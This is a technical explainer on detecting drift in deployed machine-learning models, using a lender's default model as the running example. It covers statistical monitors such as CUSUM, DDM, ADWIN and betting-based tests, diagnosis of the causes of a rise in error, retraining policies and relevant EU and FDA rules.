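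The CUSUM test often misses moderate changes. Suppose outcomes fall by half a standard deviation halfway through the 100 forecasts. The sum will typically end no lower than −25, which is still inside the limits. A Chow test at the date of the change would detect it about 70% of the time. The CUSUM test can also miss a change in slope that makes some forecasts too high and others too low, because these errors cancel.

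### Monitoring errors as they arrive

Unlike Chow's test, which examines a finished record, an error monitor for a data stream updates after every labelled case. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) surveys these monitors and notes that they may miss drift that doesn't immediately affect the model's performance.

One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. It tracks the model's error rate p over all i cases so far and the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It also stores p_min and s_min, the lowest values so far. The documentation page scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM* gives two thresholds:

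- warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- change: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

Suppose a model gets 100 of its first 1,000 cases wrong. Then s_min is about 0.95 points, and DDM signals a change when p + s reaches 12.8%. If the error rate then rises to 15%, DDM signals the change after about 700 more cases. If the rise comes after 10,000 cases instead, it takes about 1,400, because the earlier cases dilute the new errors. EDDM, a variant, monitors the gap between errors, which in this example would shrink from an average of 10 cases to 6.7. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual drift but warn that noisy data cause more false alarms.

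ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, reduces the dilution by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries cutting it at different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it signals a change and drops the older part, as scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN* explains. In the original theory the threshold is

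√[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. Suppose the error rate is 10% over 10,000 cases and then rises to 15%. With δ at 5%, the threshold falls below this five-point difference after about 3,900 new cases. Practical versions also use the variance of the errors and need far fewer cases.

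The CUSUM idea also works for streams. The monitor scores each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, subtracts an allowance, and adds the difference to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With an allowance of 12.5%, an error adds 0.875 and a correct answer subtracts 0.125, so the total tends to fall when the error rate is 10% and to rise when it is 15%.

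*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten such monitors on 16 datasets, using default settings. The monitors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. The next table comes from a preliminary test on artificial data with gradual drift. In that test, the monitors tracked naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as labels arrive.

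| Monitor | Model | Cases between false alarms | Average delay (cases) | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| ADWIN | Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| CUSUM | Naive Bayes | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| CUSUM | Hoeffding tree | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| DDM | Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| DDM | Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the tree as with naive Bayes. A false alarm rate published for one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another, and the owner needs to test the monitor with their own model.

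### Changes that cancel out

An average can stay the same while a model's predictions become wrong for everyone. Suppose the default rate among the lender's applicants with stable jobs rises from 5% to 7.5%, while the rate among the others falls from 20% to 10%. Since 80% of applicants have stable jobs, the overall default rate is still 8%. The lender now undercharges the first group and overcharges the second, but monitoring total defaults won't reveal the change. The expected squared error of the model's predictions rises, but only from 0.070 to 0.076.

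The lender can monitor each group separately, which makes the change easy to see. But only one loan in five goes to someone without a stable job, so collecting a given number of labels from that group takes five times as long as collecting them from all borrowers. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms, as each extra feature does for an input monitor.

Outcomes can also mislead any of these monitors if people have acted on the forecasts, as the doctors did in the septic shock example.

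### Why daily checks eventually cause a false alarm

False alarms accumulate over repeated checks, even when each check reuses all the earlier data and adds new data to it. With equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. It approaches 100% as checks continue, because random errors will eventually push the average past any fixed number of standard errors.

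In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that repeatedly checking a standard lower limit on an average as data arrive makes an error more likely. They drew many sequences of up to 1,000 random results with a true average of 60%, and calculated a limit that should exceed that average 10% of the time. It did so when they checked it once per sequence. When they checked it as the data arrived, the share of sequences with at least one such error quickly passed 10%.

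ADWIN's guarantee has the same weakness, because δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, not over the monitor's whole run. DDM has no such guarantee.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among all future checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i², so the first check has a level of 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. This is valid however long the monitor runs, but it makes real changes hard to detect. It treats the checks as separate chances of error, although each one reuses most of the data from the one before.

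### The betting account

Anytime-valid tests control the false alarm rate however often the analyst looks. Many of them work like a betting account. Suppose a model's error rate has been 10%, and its owner wants to detect a rise to 15%. The account starts with a balance of 1. Before each labelled case, the monitor bets on whether the model will make an error, at odds that are fair if the error rate is still 10%. The ideal bet multiplies the balance by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 after an error and by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 after a correct answer. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

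0.10 × (0.15/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.85/0.90) = 1

so the balance can't grow on average. If the error rate has fallen, the average multiplier is below 1.

Such an account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. Suppose many accounts each stop betting when they reach 20. Fair bets can't raise their average balance above 1, but if more than a twentieth of the accounts reached 20, those alone would push the average above 1. The owner can therefore check the balance after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

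If the error rate has risen to 15%, the logarithm of the balance grows on average by

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.01224

per case. The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so an alarm takes about 2.996/0.01224 ≈ 245 labelled cases. For example, 37 errors in 245 cases would bring the balance to about 22, whereas 25 errors would leave it at 0.09. Luck matters a great deal, and the standard deviation of the delay is about 210 cases.

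Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 12%, detection takes about 1,425 cases even with the ideal bet for that rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is also shorter for larger increases in loss.

The owner rarely knows the new error rate in advance. The bet designed for 15% loses money in the long run if the true rate is below about 12.4%, so it would usually miss a rise to 12%. Practical monitors therefore split the money among several bets or adjust the bet based on earlier results. The guarantee still holds as long as the monitor sets each bet before the next outcome is known.

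### Testing for harmful changes

To avoid alarms about trivial changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas let the owner choose a tolerance ε, and raise an alarm only if

lower limit for new error > upper limit for old error + ε

The upper limit on the old error rate comes from a fixed set of labelled cases. The lower limit on the new error rate changes as labels arrive and is anytime-valid, meaning that its guarantee holds however often it is checked. If the old error rate is 10%, its upper limit is 12.5% and the tolerance is five points, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower limit on the new error rate exceeds 17.5%. The method works for any measure of error with a fixed maximum and doesn't assume a particular type of shift.

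Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They fed it altered digits in batches of 50 and repeated each test 50 times. Only moving the digit within the picture consistently caused an alarm, although to a person it looks like the least harmful of the alterations they tried. In another test, a model gave each photograph a set of possible answers that was meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced this rate by more than the tolerance of five points.

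This test can average the new error over the whole time since deployment, which allows the distribution to keep changing but delays alarms about late changes. If a model makes 10% errors for 10,000 cases and 20% afterwards, its average error takes another 30,000 cases to reach 17.5%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case. The guarantee then applies to the average time until a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ cases if each test has level δ. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases before a false alarm, the owner would need to set δ to 0.01%.

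### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that ignores mild covariate shift. It measures how strange each new case is, for instance by the gap between forecast and outcome, and calculates the share of earlier cases at least as strange. This share is called a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the monitor can make fair bets on it. A bet on small values might multiply its balance by 1.5 − p, which is 1.48 if p is 0.02 and 0.6 if p is 0.9.

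An ordinary monitor of this kind responds to any change, even a harmless one. WATCH therefore keeps a second account for bets on the inputs alone. When this account signals a shift, WATCH uses a classifier to reweight the old cases, much as PAPE does. It then uses the main account to test whether the outcomes still fit the reweighted cases.

| Account for inputs | Main account | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
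| Signals a change | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Signals a change | Raises an alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Raises an alarm | Concept drift |

The second diagnosis could be wrong, because concept drift combined with a change in the inputs would also trigger both accounts. The false alarm guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm could also mean that the classifier estimated them badly.

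In one test, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in American medical spending data after the first 500 of 3,000 new cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The ordinary account still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In tests with brightened photographs, WATCH adapted to mild and moderate changes and raised an alarm only at the strongest level.

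They also compared its average delay in detecting concept drift with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Both methods had a false alarm limit of 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

WATCH detected drift at least three times faster than the other monitor, but the two test different things. The slower monitor tracked only whether each outcome fell outside its prediction interval, while WATCH measured how unusual each outcome was, which gives more information per case. WATCH can also raise an alarm when outcomes become easier to predict, because its test responds to large p-values as well as small ones.

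### When the change comes late

A model may work well for months before anything changes, and a betting account loses money during that time. In the example above, the logarithm of the balance falls by about 0.011 per case while the error rate is still 10%. After 10,000 cases the account is almost empty, and the balance would then need about 9,150 cases at a 15% error rate to reach 20.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the initial balance of 1 among accounts that start at different times. Each account holds its share as cash until its starting date. Later accounts get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough that even a late account has some money. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total.

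The next table applies their shares to the example of errors rising from 10% to 15%. The last column shows how many cases the account opened at the time of the change would need to reach 20 by itself.

| Cases before the change | Delay with a single account | Delay with a new account at every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 1,135 | 1,156 |
| 10,000 | 9,150 | 1,390 |
| 100,000 | 89,300 | 1,615 |

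With a single account, the delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, but with restarts it grows only with the logarithm of that time. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with an anytime guarantee can avoid logarithmic growth. Methods that control only the average time until a false alarm can avoid this growth, but they are almost certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Their own experiments use a score calculated from each input, such as the model's confidence, and need no outcomes. With such scores, the method can't detect concept drift that leaves them unchanged. In one simulation, an earlier betting method took a median of 24 cases to detect an immediate shift and 216 to detect a shift after 4,000 normal cases. For the later shift, the new method detected 90% of the changes within 72 cases, while the earlier method needed 245 cases to detect as many. In a test with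 corrupted photographs after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 cases for the new method and 245 for the earlier one.

### A false alarm rate that is measured but not proved

Safety classifiers decide whether a message to a chatbot is harmful. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026), Leong notes that true labels for such messages rarely arrive in real time, and monitors the classifier's scores instead.

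Leong tested four classifiers on five types of shift, such as paraphrased harmful prompts and real attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. Each combination was run with 20 random repetitions and two window lengths, for a total of 800 tests. In each test, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. Leong also ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and set the alarm threshold so that the largest distance between the two sets of scores exceeded it in only 3% of those streams.

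The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 tests, or 86.8%. A test counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. These results show that the monitor can detect an influx of harmful prompts, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy, since a classifier that correctly gives harmful prompts high scores would also trigger an alarm.

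False alarm rates on the 500-prompt streams without a shift ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. If the rates per 500 prompts stayed the same, a service that handles 5,000 prompts a day would have at least one false alarm on roughly 18% to 63% of days. More varied traffic can also raise the rates. For one classifier, adding harmless prompts from other sources, such as creative writing, raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

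Leong also tested a betting method that opens an account at every prompt and keeps the latest 50 running. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% for every classifier. But each account starts with a full balance, unlike those of Liu and colleagues, and the correction for running 50 at once covers only 50 prompts. Leong therefore presents the rate as a measurement on the tested streams and "not as a proven anytime bound". The measured rate may be too low, because the scores in the test streams were drawn from the same 500 that served as reference data.

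### Combining a few true labels with many machine-made ones

For chatbots and image classifiers, a person can often supply the true label, but only for a small share of cases. Another AI model can label the rest cheaply, though it will make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the few true labels to correct for these mistakes:

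estimated error = M + (T − m)

M is the error rate according to the machine's labels on cases without a true label. On the cases that people have labelled, T is the error rate according to the people's labels, and m is the error rate according to the machine's. Suppose the machine's labels imply an error rate of 18% on 1,500 cases without a true label. On 100 other cases, which people have labelled, the machine's labels imply 17% and the people's labels imply 12%. The machine's labels overstate the error rate by about five points, so the corrected estimate is 18% + (12% − 17%) = 13%.

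The correction is right on average however bad the machine's labels are, as long as people label a random sample of the same cases. Good machine labels make the estimate less variable because T and m then share most of their random variation, but poor ones can make it more variable. The full method therefore multiplies M and m by a weight estimated from recent cases. If the machine's labels are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the true labels.

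Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In their main experiments, each step provided one true label and 15 machine-made ones. In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor that used both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the true labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

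They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several standard tests. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, which a larger model had failed to answer correctly. The small model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while a monitor using only true labels raised one at about step 530. The machine-made labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%.

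A better labelling model helps more. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, but most of the delay remained. The experiments allowed a false alarm probability of 25% by default, and a stricter limit would have made the alarms later. The saving is worthwhile if human labels are expensive and machine labels cost almost nothing, but 15 machine-made labels per step were far less effective than 15 true ones.

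### Late labels and samples of cases

The 245 cases in the betting example all have known outcomes. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month gets 245 new borrowers in about a week, but it waits up to a year to learn whether they default. A more sensitive test could therefore shorten the total delay by only a few days.

Bad outcomes also tend to arrive before good ones. A borrower can default within a few months, but the lender can't rule out a default until the year is over, so the first results from a new group of loans will all be defaults. If the lender updates its betting account as soon as it learns each outcome, and each default counts as an error, eight in a row multiply the balance by 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 and raise an alarm, even if nothing has changed.

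The lender can prevent this by waiting until every loan in the group is a year old, or by comparing loans at the same age. If 2% of past borrowers defaulted within four months, the lender can check whether the rate is the same for loans that have just reached four months. This gives an answer eight months sooner, but it can't detect a change that affects only later defaults.

When people have to create the labels, the owner should choose the cases at random. If a company checks only the answers that customers complain about, it will find a high error rate whether or not the model has changed. Checking 50 random answers a day would provide the 245 cases in five days.

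The owner can check some kinds of case more often than others if it corrects for this. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a day and is unsure about 1,000 of them. It gets 400 of the unsure cases and 600 of the others wrong, so its true error rate is 10%. The owner checks one in ten of the unsure cases and one in 100 of the others, and typically finds 40 errors among 100 cases and six among 90. The raw error rate is 46/190, or 24%. Counting each unsure case ten times and each of the others 100 times gives the right answer:

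(40 × 10 + 6 × 100) / 10,000 = 10%

Checking more of the unsure cases makes this estimate slightly less precise. Its standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of 190 cases, because most of the errors are among the confident answers that the owner seldom checks.

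## What should be done after an alarm?

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. If new software misrecords applicants' jobs, the lender should repair the software, because retraining would only fit the model to faulty records. If borrowers have become riskier, there is nothing to repair. The lender can check the possible causes in this order:

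1. Chance: is the change larger than random variation would produce?
2. Data fault: has anyone changed how the lender collects or processes its data?
3. Changed population: does the new mix of applicants explain the loss of accuracy?
4. Changed relation: do similar applicants now default at a different rate?

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a similar order for credit models. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay, so a higher value is better. Wang resamples the old and new loans many times to get a 95% range for the percentage fall in KS, and continues the diagnosis only if the whole range lies beyond a limit, such as a fall of 20%. In one simulated case KS fell by 20.5%, but the range included values on both sides of the limit, so Wang advises monitoring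 more often without changing the model.

The next steps are to reweight the old loans to match the new mix of products and applicants. In one simulation, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5% as a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers. The reweighted old loans had a KS of 20.7%, so the new mix explained the fall. In another simulation, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the reweighted old loans had a KS of 75.4%, which suggested that the model was the cause.

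Wang's order has no step for data faults, which can make reweighting badly wrong. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When customers really became less active, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. When a failed database lookup set the activity of half the customers to zero, reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated active customers with missing records as if they had stopped listening.

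A few phone calls may be enough to find such a fault. Suppose the recorded share of applicants with stable jobs falls from 80% to 60%. If the software has misrecorded a quarter of the stable jobs, half of the applicants now listed without a stable job actually have one. The lender could call the employers of 20 such applicants, and should find about ten errors if the software is at fault and almost none if the fall is real.

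### Splitting a rise in error

Once the data are sound, the lender can estimate how much of a rise in error came from the mix of applicants, P(X), and how much from the relation, P(Y|X). Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the split as

new error − old error = (E_new[L_old] − E_old[L_old]) + E_new[L_new − L_old]

L_old is the model's expected error for an applicant of a given kind under the old relation, and L_new is the same under the new relation. E_old and E_new are averages over the old and new applicants. Only the mix of applicants changes in the first part, and only the relation changes in the second.

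Suppose the share of applicants with stable jobs falls from 80% to 60% and default rates rise in both groups, but the lender keeps its old forecasts of 5% and 20%.

| Applicants with stable jobs | Default rates (stable jobs, others) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5%, 20% | 0.070 |
| 60% | 5%, 20% | 0.0925 |
| 60% | 7.5%, 25% | 0.118 |

The error rises by 0.048, of which 0.0225 comes from the change in P(X) and 0.0255 from the change in P(Y|X). The lender can calculate the first part as soon as the applications arrive, but the second requires new outcomes. The sizes of the two parts depend slightly on the order of the steps. If the default rates change first, each part is 0.024.

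As in the earlier example of concept drift, retraining would recover little of the second part, only 0.0014, because most of it comes from defaults having become harder to predict.

The method fails if some new applicants are unlike any old ones. Suppose a fifth of the new applicants are self-employed, the lender has no earlier records of such people, and 30% of them default. The lender can't fill in the middle row of the table, because it doesn't know how often the self-employed would have defaulted under the old conditions. Their default rate may always have been 30%, or it may have just doubled.

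Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two relations only on a shared distribution, made up of the kinds of cases that are common in both datasets. Each kind gets a weight proportional to p × q/(p + q), where p and q are its old and new shares. If the new applicants are 60% with stable jobs, 20% without and 20% self-employed, the shared distribution is 77% with stable jobs, 23% without and nobody self-employed. If the model forecasts 20% for the self-employed and the other default rates are 7.5% and 25%, the error rises from 0.070 to 0.124:

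| Source of the increase | Size | Remedy suggested by Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar applicants who are hard to predict | 0.003 | Reweight the old data |
| A changed relation among familiar applicants | 0.024 | Collect new outcomes or find better features |
| Applicants who were rare or absent before | 0.027 | Collect outcomes for those applicants |

The boundary between the first and last rows is somewhat arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on how the analyst defines the shared distribution.

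### Finding the groups that lost most

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one group. Singh and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT to find such groups. The user chooses the minimum group size and the minimum loss of accuracy that matter. SHIFT then tests whether a change in P(X) has caused a larger loss than that in any group of at least that size, and runs a separate test for P(Y|X). If either test finds such a group, a second stage looks for a few features that could explain the loss.

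With enough groups, one will always look bad by chance. SHIFT therefore uses part of the data to find a suspicious group and the rest to test it. This protects against overfitting but leaves less data for each step. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful change in P(X) 94% of the time but a harmful change in P(Y|X) only 56% of the time, so a negative result is weak evidence that no harmful change occurred.

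Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Average accuracy fell by 13.7 points, but in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data it fell by 19.4. They compared ordinary retraining with an update limited to the affected group and to the demographic features that SHIFT flagged. The AUC was 0.692 for the original model, 0.730 after retraining and 0.748 after the limited update. Ordinary retraining harmed one group, where the AUC was 0.418, worse than random guessing, compared with 0.664 after the limited update. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons, so the limited update may not be better. The results are still a good reason to check each group before replacing a model for everyone.

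Their second case turned out to be partly a data fault. A model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from a university hospital to one that serves poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, SHIFT no longer detected a significant loss from P(X) in any group.

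### Reproducing a fault on old records

Leest and colleagues can also estimate how much a repair would help before anyone makes it. They copy the fault onto old, labelled cases, which they reweight to match the current population using only features that the fault has not affected. They then compare the model's performance on those cases with and without the fault.

They tested this on 15 datasets with simulated faults. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in estimates of the current accuracy of models that predict loan default.

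| What the estimate takes into account | Missing data | Changed calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes no change) | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| The population only | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| The fault only | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The advantage depended on the measure. For the F1 score of the same models, assuming no change was slightly better than accounting for both when data were missing.

In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, the most noticeable fault was not always the most worth repairing. In week 6, customer profile lookups failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing them would have helped little. A change in how the system classified payment methods did more damage. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. Most of the experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, though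 identifying faults is often the hardest part. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified.

### Matching the response to the cause

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The change could be due to chance | Collect more data before acting |
| A fault in the data | Repair it and reassess the affected applicants |
| More applicants of a familiar, riskier kind | Keep correct forecasts and set aside more for losses; reweight and refit a model that is too simple |
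| Unfamiliar applicants | Let people decide these cases while outcomes accumulate |
| Forecasts too high or too low for everyone | Recalibrate |
| Particular relations have changed | Retrain on recent data or add features |
| The trouble began with a new version of the model | Return to the previous version |
| The model does worse than the available alternative | Withdraw it |

Recalibration adjusts all the forecasts with a simple formula and needs far less data than retraining. Suppose the lender's default rates rise to 7.5% and 25%, or 11% overall. The lender can multiply every borrower's odds of default by the same number, chosen to bring the average forecast to 11%. Its two forecasts then become 7.1% and 26.6%, close to the new default rates. With 1,000 recent loans, the lender can estimate the overall rate with a standard error of one percentage point, but a separate estimate for the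 200 borrowers without stable jobs would have a standard error of three points.

Returning to an older model works best when the newer version caused the problem or when old conditions have come back. If borrowers have changed permanently, the older model may be even more outdated than the current one.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues automate the choice between such responses. Their system labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. While that limit stays below a threshold, the system makes only minor corrections, such as recalibration. Above the threshold, it hands cases over to people and then returns to an older model or retrains. On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, it had no safety violations, compared with 46 for a monitor that only raised alarms and 9 for scheduled retraining.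 It also cost about 40% less than scheduled retraining, although the researchers assigned the costs themselves.

With a small sample, such a system can stop using a model whose error rate is probably acceptable. If 12 of 100 labelled cases are errors, a standard 95% upper limit for a single check is about 24%, which would exceed a threshold of 20%. For the lender, the limit would also be based on loans made a year ago.

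### When resetting a model makes it worse

Many systems respond to an alarm by discarding the model and starting again. Vaquet and Hinder tested whether this helps. They generated 500 artificial data streams of each of four types. Each stream had 1,000 cases and a sudden change in P(Y|X) near the middle. They combined three kinds of model with three drift detectors, and each alarm reset the model. All the models also updated continuously, so the test compared resetting a model with letting it keep adapting.

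Resets clearly helped on the streams with the most severe change, where the labels flipped. On one type of stream with mild change, models did worse when the detector correctly signalled the drift than when it missed it. More false alarms went with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of stream type, model and detector, and with lower error in two. A longer delay before the first alarm went with higher error in 23 combinations and lower error in three. Repeated correct alarms also tended to go with higher error. These correlations don't prove that the resets caused all the extra error, because streams that are hard to predict may cause both errors and alarms.

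Resets can do harm, however, because an estimate based on only a few new outcomes can be less accurate than the outdated one it replaces. Suppose the default rate among applicants without stable jobs rises from 20% to 22%, so the old estimate is wrong by two points. A lender that discards it needs about 430 new outcomes before chance error in the new estimate typically falls to two points. If the rate rises to 40% instead, the old estimate is wrong by 20 points, and six new outcomes are typically enough to bring chance error down to that level.

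### Scheduled or triggered retraining

The lender could retrain at fixed intervals or wait for an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a new model took time to train and deploy. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
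|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN signals a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold was often triggered by random variation and used up most of its retrainings before the drift began. ADWIN usually failed to detect gradual drift. The threshold's advantage under recurring drift was too small to be statistically reliable.

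On loan data from LendingClub, scheduled retraining also did best, with 70.4% accuracy compared with 69.2% for ADWIN and 66.7% for the threshold. When the models learned from every new case, the retraining policy hardly mattered, and never retraining did as well as any other. But Dasari added artificial drift to the loan data and assumed that every outcome was known immediately, which is not true of real loans.

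Better retraining triggers may change the ranking. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a policy that learned when to retrain beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even when labels arrived late. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well future models will perform.

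Suppose each default costs the lender 4,000 and retraining costs 60,000. If default forecasts are three percentage points too low on 1,000 loans a month, the uncovered losses are 120,000 a month, and a retrained model that corrects the forecasts pays for itself in two weeks. If the forecasts are only a tenth of a point too low, retraining takes 15 months to pay for itself.

A sensible compromise for the lender is to retrain on a schedule and investigate when an alarm goes off, retraining early if necessary. The schedule has to leave enough time for each update to finish. Dasari found that when training and deployment took slightly longer than the scheduled interval, the system skipped every second retraining.

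### A monitoring plan for the lender

The lender should write its plan before the first alarm, when nobody is under pressure to explain the result away. With 1,000 loans a month, the plan might include these checks:

| Check | Threshold | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with stable jobs, monthly | Below 77% | Data engineer, within two days |
| Defaults within four months of the loan, quarterly | More than 80 per 3,000 loans | Credit analyst, within a week |
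| Default rate of year-old loans in each job group, quarterly | Whole 95% range more than one point above the forecast | Risk manager, within a week |

If the true share of stable jobs is still 80%, the first check would be triggered by chance in about 1% of months. If the share has fallen to 75%, the check would be triggered more than 90% of the time. For the second check, the lender would normally expect 60 early defaults. If the overall default rate rose from 8% to 11% and early defaults rose in proportion, the check would detect the change in a given quarter only a little more than half the time. The third check gives the most reliable evidence about the learned relation, but its result comes a year late.

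For each application, the lender should log the raw inputs, the values the model received, the forecast, the decision and the eventual outcome, with dates. It should also record the versions of the model and the data software, whether each database lookup succeeded, and how old the retrieved data were. Leest and colleagues use such records to identify and reproduce faults.

The lender will eventually learn the outcome of every loan it approves. If it refuses some applicants because of the model, it should approve a few of them at random to learn whether they repay. It should also verify the jobs of about 50 randomly chosen applicants a month, which would reveal software faults and false claims.

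The engineer may repair a fault immediately. The risk manager should have the authority to change prices, limit lending or suspend the model without the consent of the team that built it. Someone outside that team should approve any replacement. Before approving it, they should compare it with the current model, separately for each important group, on recent loans that neither model was trained on. They should also check whether the lender's own decisions have affected the outcomes in the new training data.

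While investigating an alarm, the lender could add a margin to its forecast losses, reduce the maximum loan and send unfamiliar applications to a loan officer. Each temporary measure needs an end date, or it may outlast the problem. The lender should also keep the previous model ready to use and test it occasionally to make sure it still runs.

### Legal duties

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies that provide high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as they are in use. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

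*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU AI Act's main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For most systems in use by those dates, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that plans a major redesign after an alarm should therefore check whether the redesign would bring an older model under the Act.

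The start date for the monitoring duty is less clear, because the postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems but doesn't mention Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some products in Annex I.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make to a model, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan.
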